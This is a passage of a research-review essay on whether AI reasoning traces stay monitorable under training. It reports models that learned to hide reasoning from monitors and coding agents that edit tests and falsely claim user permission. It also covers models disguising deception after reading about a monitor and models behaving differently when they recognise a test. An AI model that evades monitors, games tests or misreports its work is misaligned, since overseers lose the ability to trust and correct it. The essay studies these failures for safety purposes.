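Later work suggests that the result is not limited to OpenAI's models. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced it on open models in two settings. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes another open model that was trained to evade a monitor. It cheated on 86.3% of programming problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues trained models against a monitor on some tasks and found that the models also hid dangerous reasoning on tasks they had not seen in training.

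Claim checks may not fail in the same way, because satisfying them requires a different change in behavior. An agent can stop writing "let's skip the tests" and still skip them, since it doesn't need to write the sentence to do so. But to stop making false claims about a document, a model may have to read the document properly, which usually helps with the task as well. This could explain why rewards for accurate claims have worked fairly well so far.

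But those experiments didn't include a reward for cheating. The chemistry and question-answering models had to reach a known correct answer, and they could get the highest reward with an accurate trace. A coding agent, by contrast, can sometimes get a higher reward by editing the tests. If it has been justifying the edit with a false claim that the user allowed it, a penalty for false claims could lead it to stop editing the tests, or to keep editing them without the justification.

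Researchers could test premise 4 directly by repeating OpenAI's experiment with a penalty for failed claim checks instead of suspicious thoughts. They would need to restore the original tests to measure cheating, then compare how often cheating and honest traces failed the checks before and after training. A fall in failed checks alone would not test the premise, as the Ecuadorian firms' matching increases in revenue and costs show.

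### Selection and knowledge from text

Using a check for selection puts weaker pressure on a model than using it for reward, but both favour behaviour the check misses. While training a frontier model, OpenAI used cases flagged by its monitor to decide which faults in the training environments to repair first. Baker and colleagues point out that cheating the monitor missed would keep earning rewards, so the model might drift towards it, though they had found no evidence of this.

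Suppose that each training run has a 60% chance of producing an honest model, a 30% chance of producing one that misbehaves in a way a check catches, and a 10% chance of producing one that misbehaves in a way the check misses. A developer who retrains until a model passes will end up with a misbehaving model in 10 out of 70 cases, or about 14%. That is much better than the 40% chance if the developer released the first model. But all the remaining misconduct is the kind the check misses, so passing the check again provides no further reassurance.

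Using a check to select individual outputs seems safer than training on it. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to discard suspicious attempts and keep the first that passed. Few cheating solutions got through from the agent that had never trained against the monitor, but the number from the agent trained against it began rising quickly about a quarter of the way into training. However, the first agent often produced nothing acceptable in 32 attempts.

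Models can change their reasoning traces after learning about a monitor, even without reward or selection. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on synthetic documents that taught them to hide known product defects from customers. They then trained some models on more of these documents and others on documents about a monitor that inspects reasoning traces. The monitor documents taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to disguise its reasoning, and its rate of undetected deception rose from 1.7% to 25.7%. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning.

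The effect was weaker in a harder task that involved stealing login credentials, where the model depended more on its written reasoning. Across eight models, those better at controlling what they wrote in their traces were better at evading the monitor (r = 0.80). Haskins and colleagues also found that the routes can reinforce each other. When they rewarded models for results, those with information about the monitor learned to cheat undetected substantially faster than those without it.

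Nobody has shown that models react this way to descriptions of claim checks. It might be easier for them than for an informed suspect, since they can usually see the inputs they have to match.

### Keeping some checks out of training

One response is to use some checks only for measurement, not for training. Baker and colleagues argue that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model or higher running costs, to keep traces informative. OpenAI advised against strong training pressure on traces and urged extreme caution even with light pressure, because it is hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intent.

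In OpenAI's frontier training run, a monitor that read traces and actions caught 95% of cases of two widespread forms of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions. That advantage could be lost if models learn to write traces that pass the checks. Keeping some checks out of training also makes improvements easier to interpret. The medical results are more convincing than the chemistry results largely because an independent judge and physicians assessed the medical model.

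A check kept out of training needs to cover something the training check doesn't. A second judge of the same claims could reveal that a model had learned to exploit the first judge's weaknesses, but not that it had moved its misleading statements to subjects neither judge examines. A developer who rewards accurate quotations and test counts in training could keep out direct measures of misconduct, reruns that look for influences the trace omits, and checks on claims about permission.

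Even a reserved check may not stay independent. A developer who retrains a model because it failed the check has used the check for selection, and the model may also read about the check. Mitrani and colleagues' results suggest that learning to evade one monitor could make a model harder to monitor elsewhere. Grading only final outputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can still make traces look misleadingly safe. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen and proposes a remedy for each. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces too. Second, because a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace.

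Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that training a model against detectors that read its activations could also teach it to disguise its deception.

Keeping every check out of training would also mean giving up the drop in unsupported medical claims from 31.8% to 4.7%, and traces could still become less informative, because outcome rewards can have that effect even without a monitor. A reasonable compromise is to reward accurate claims in a separate evidence summary, as the medical study did, and leave the trace ungraded. Users would get claims they can check, and training would put less pressure on the trace, though rewarding the summary could still affect it.

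Developers can also train for informative traces without using a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* has the model write several traces and outputs for each prompt, then rewards a trace for making its own output more predictable than the other traces do. For example, if the output is a program with a probability of 0.4 given its own trace and 0.1 on average across all the traces, the reward is the logarithm of 4, adjusted for the program's length. A bland trace that could precede any program gets almost no reward.

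In the model that had learned to evade its monitor, this training cut cheating from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%. Another model, which had learned from documents to hide product defects, gave fewer deceptive replies after the training, and the monitor caught 93.1% of them, up from 39.5%. Nobody yet knows whether these gains persist under further training or deliberate evasion. The reward is also based on the link between the trace and the output, so it doesn't ensure that the trace describes the input correctly.

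Training can also reward added detail directly. In the puzzle experiments, Yu and colleagues added rewards for traces that affected the answer or were complete enough for a second model to follow. Both qualities improved, and accuracy stayed about the same. Restating the question would have been an easy way to game the completeness measure, but the gain remained after the researchers removed any restatement.

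All these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, GPT-6 Astra usually recognised that the tool results were fake. Models may also be able to withhold reasoning they normally write down. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon generally puts its reasoning in the trace but can suppress information when instructed to. A developer should therefore run reserved checks on stored traces from ordinary use as well as on tests, and compare the failure rates on similar tasks. A much lower rate in tests would suggest that the model is more careful when it expects to be checked.
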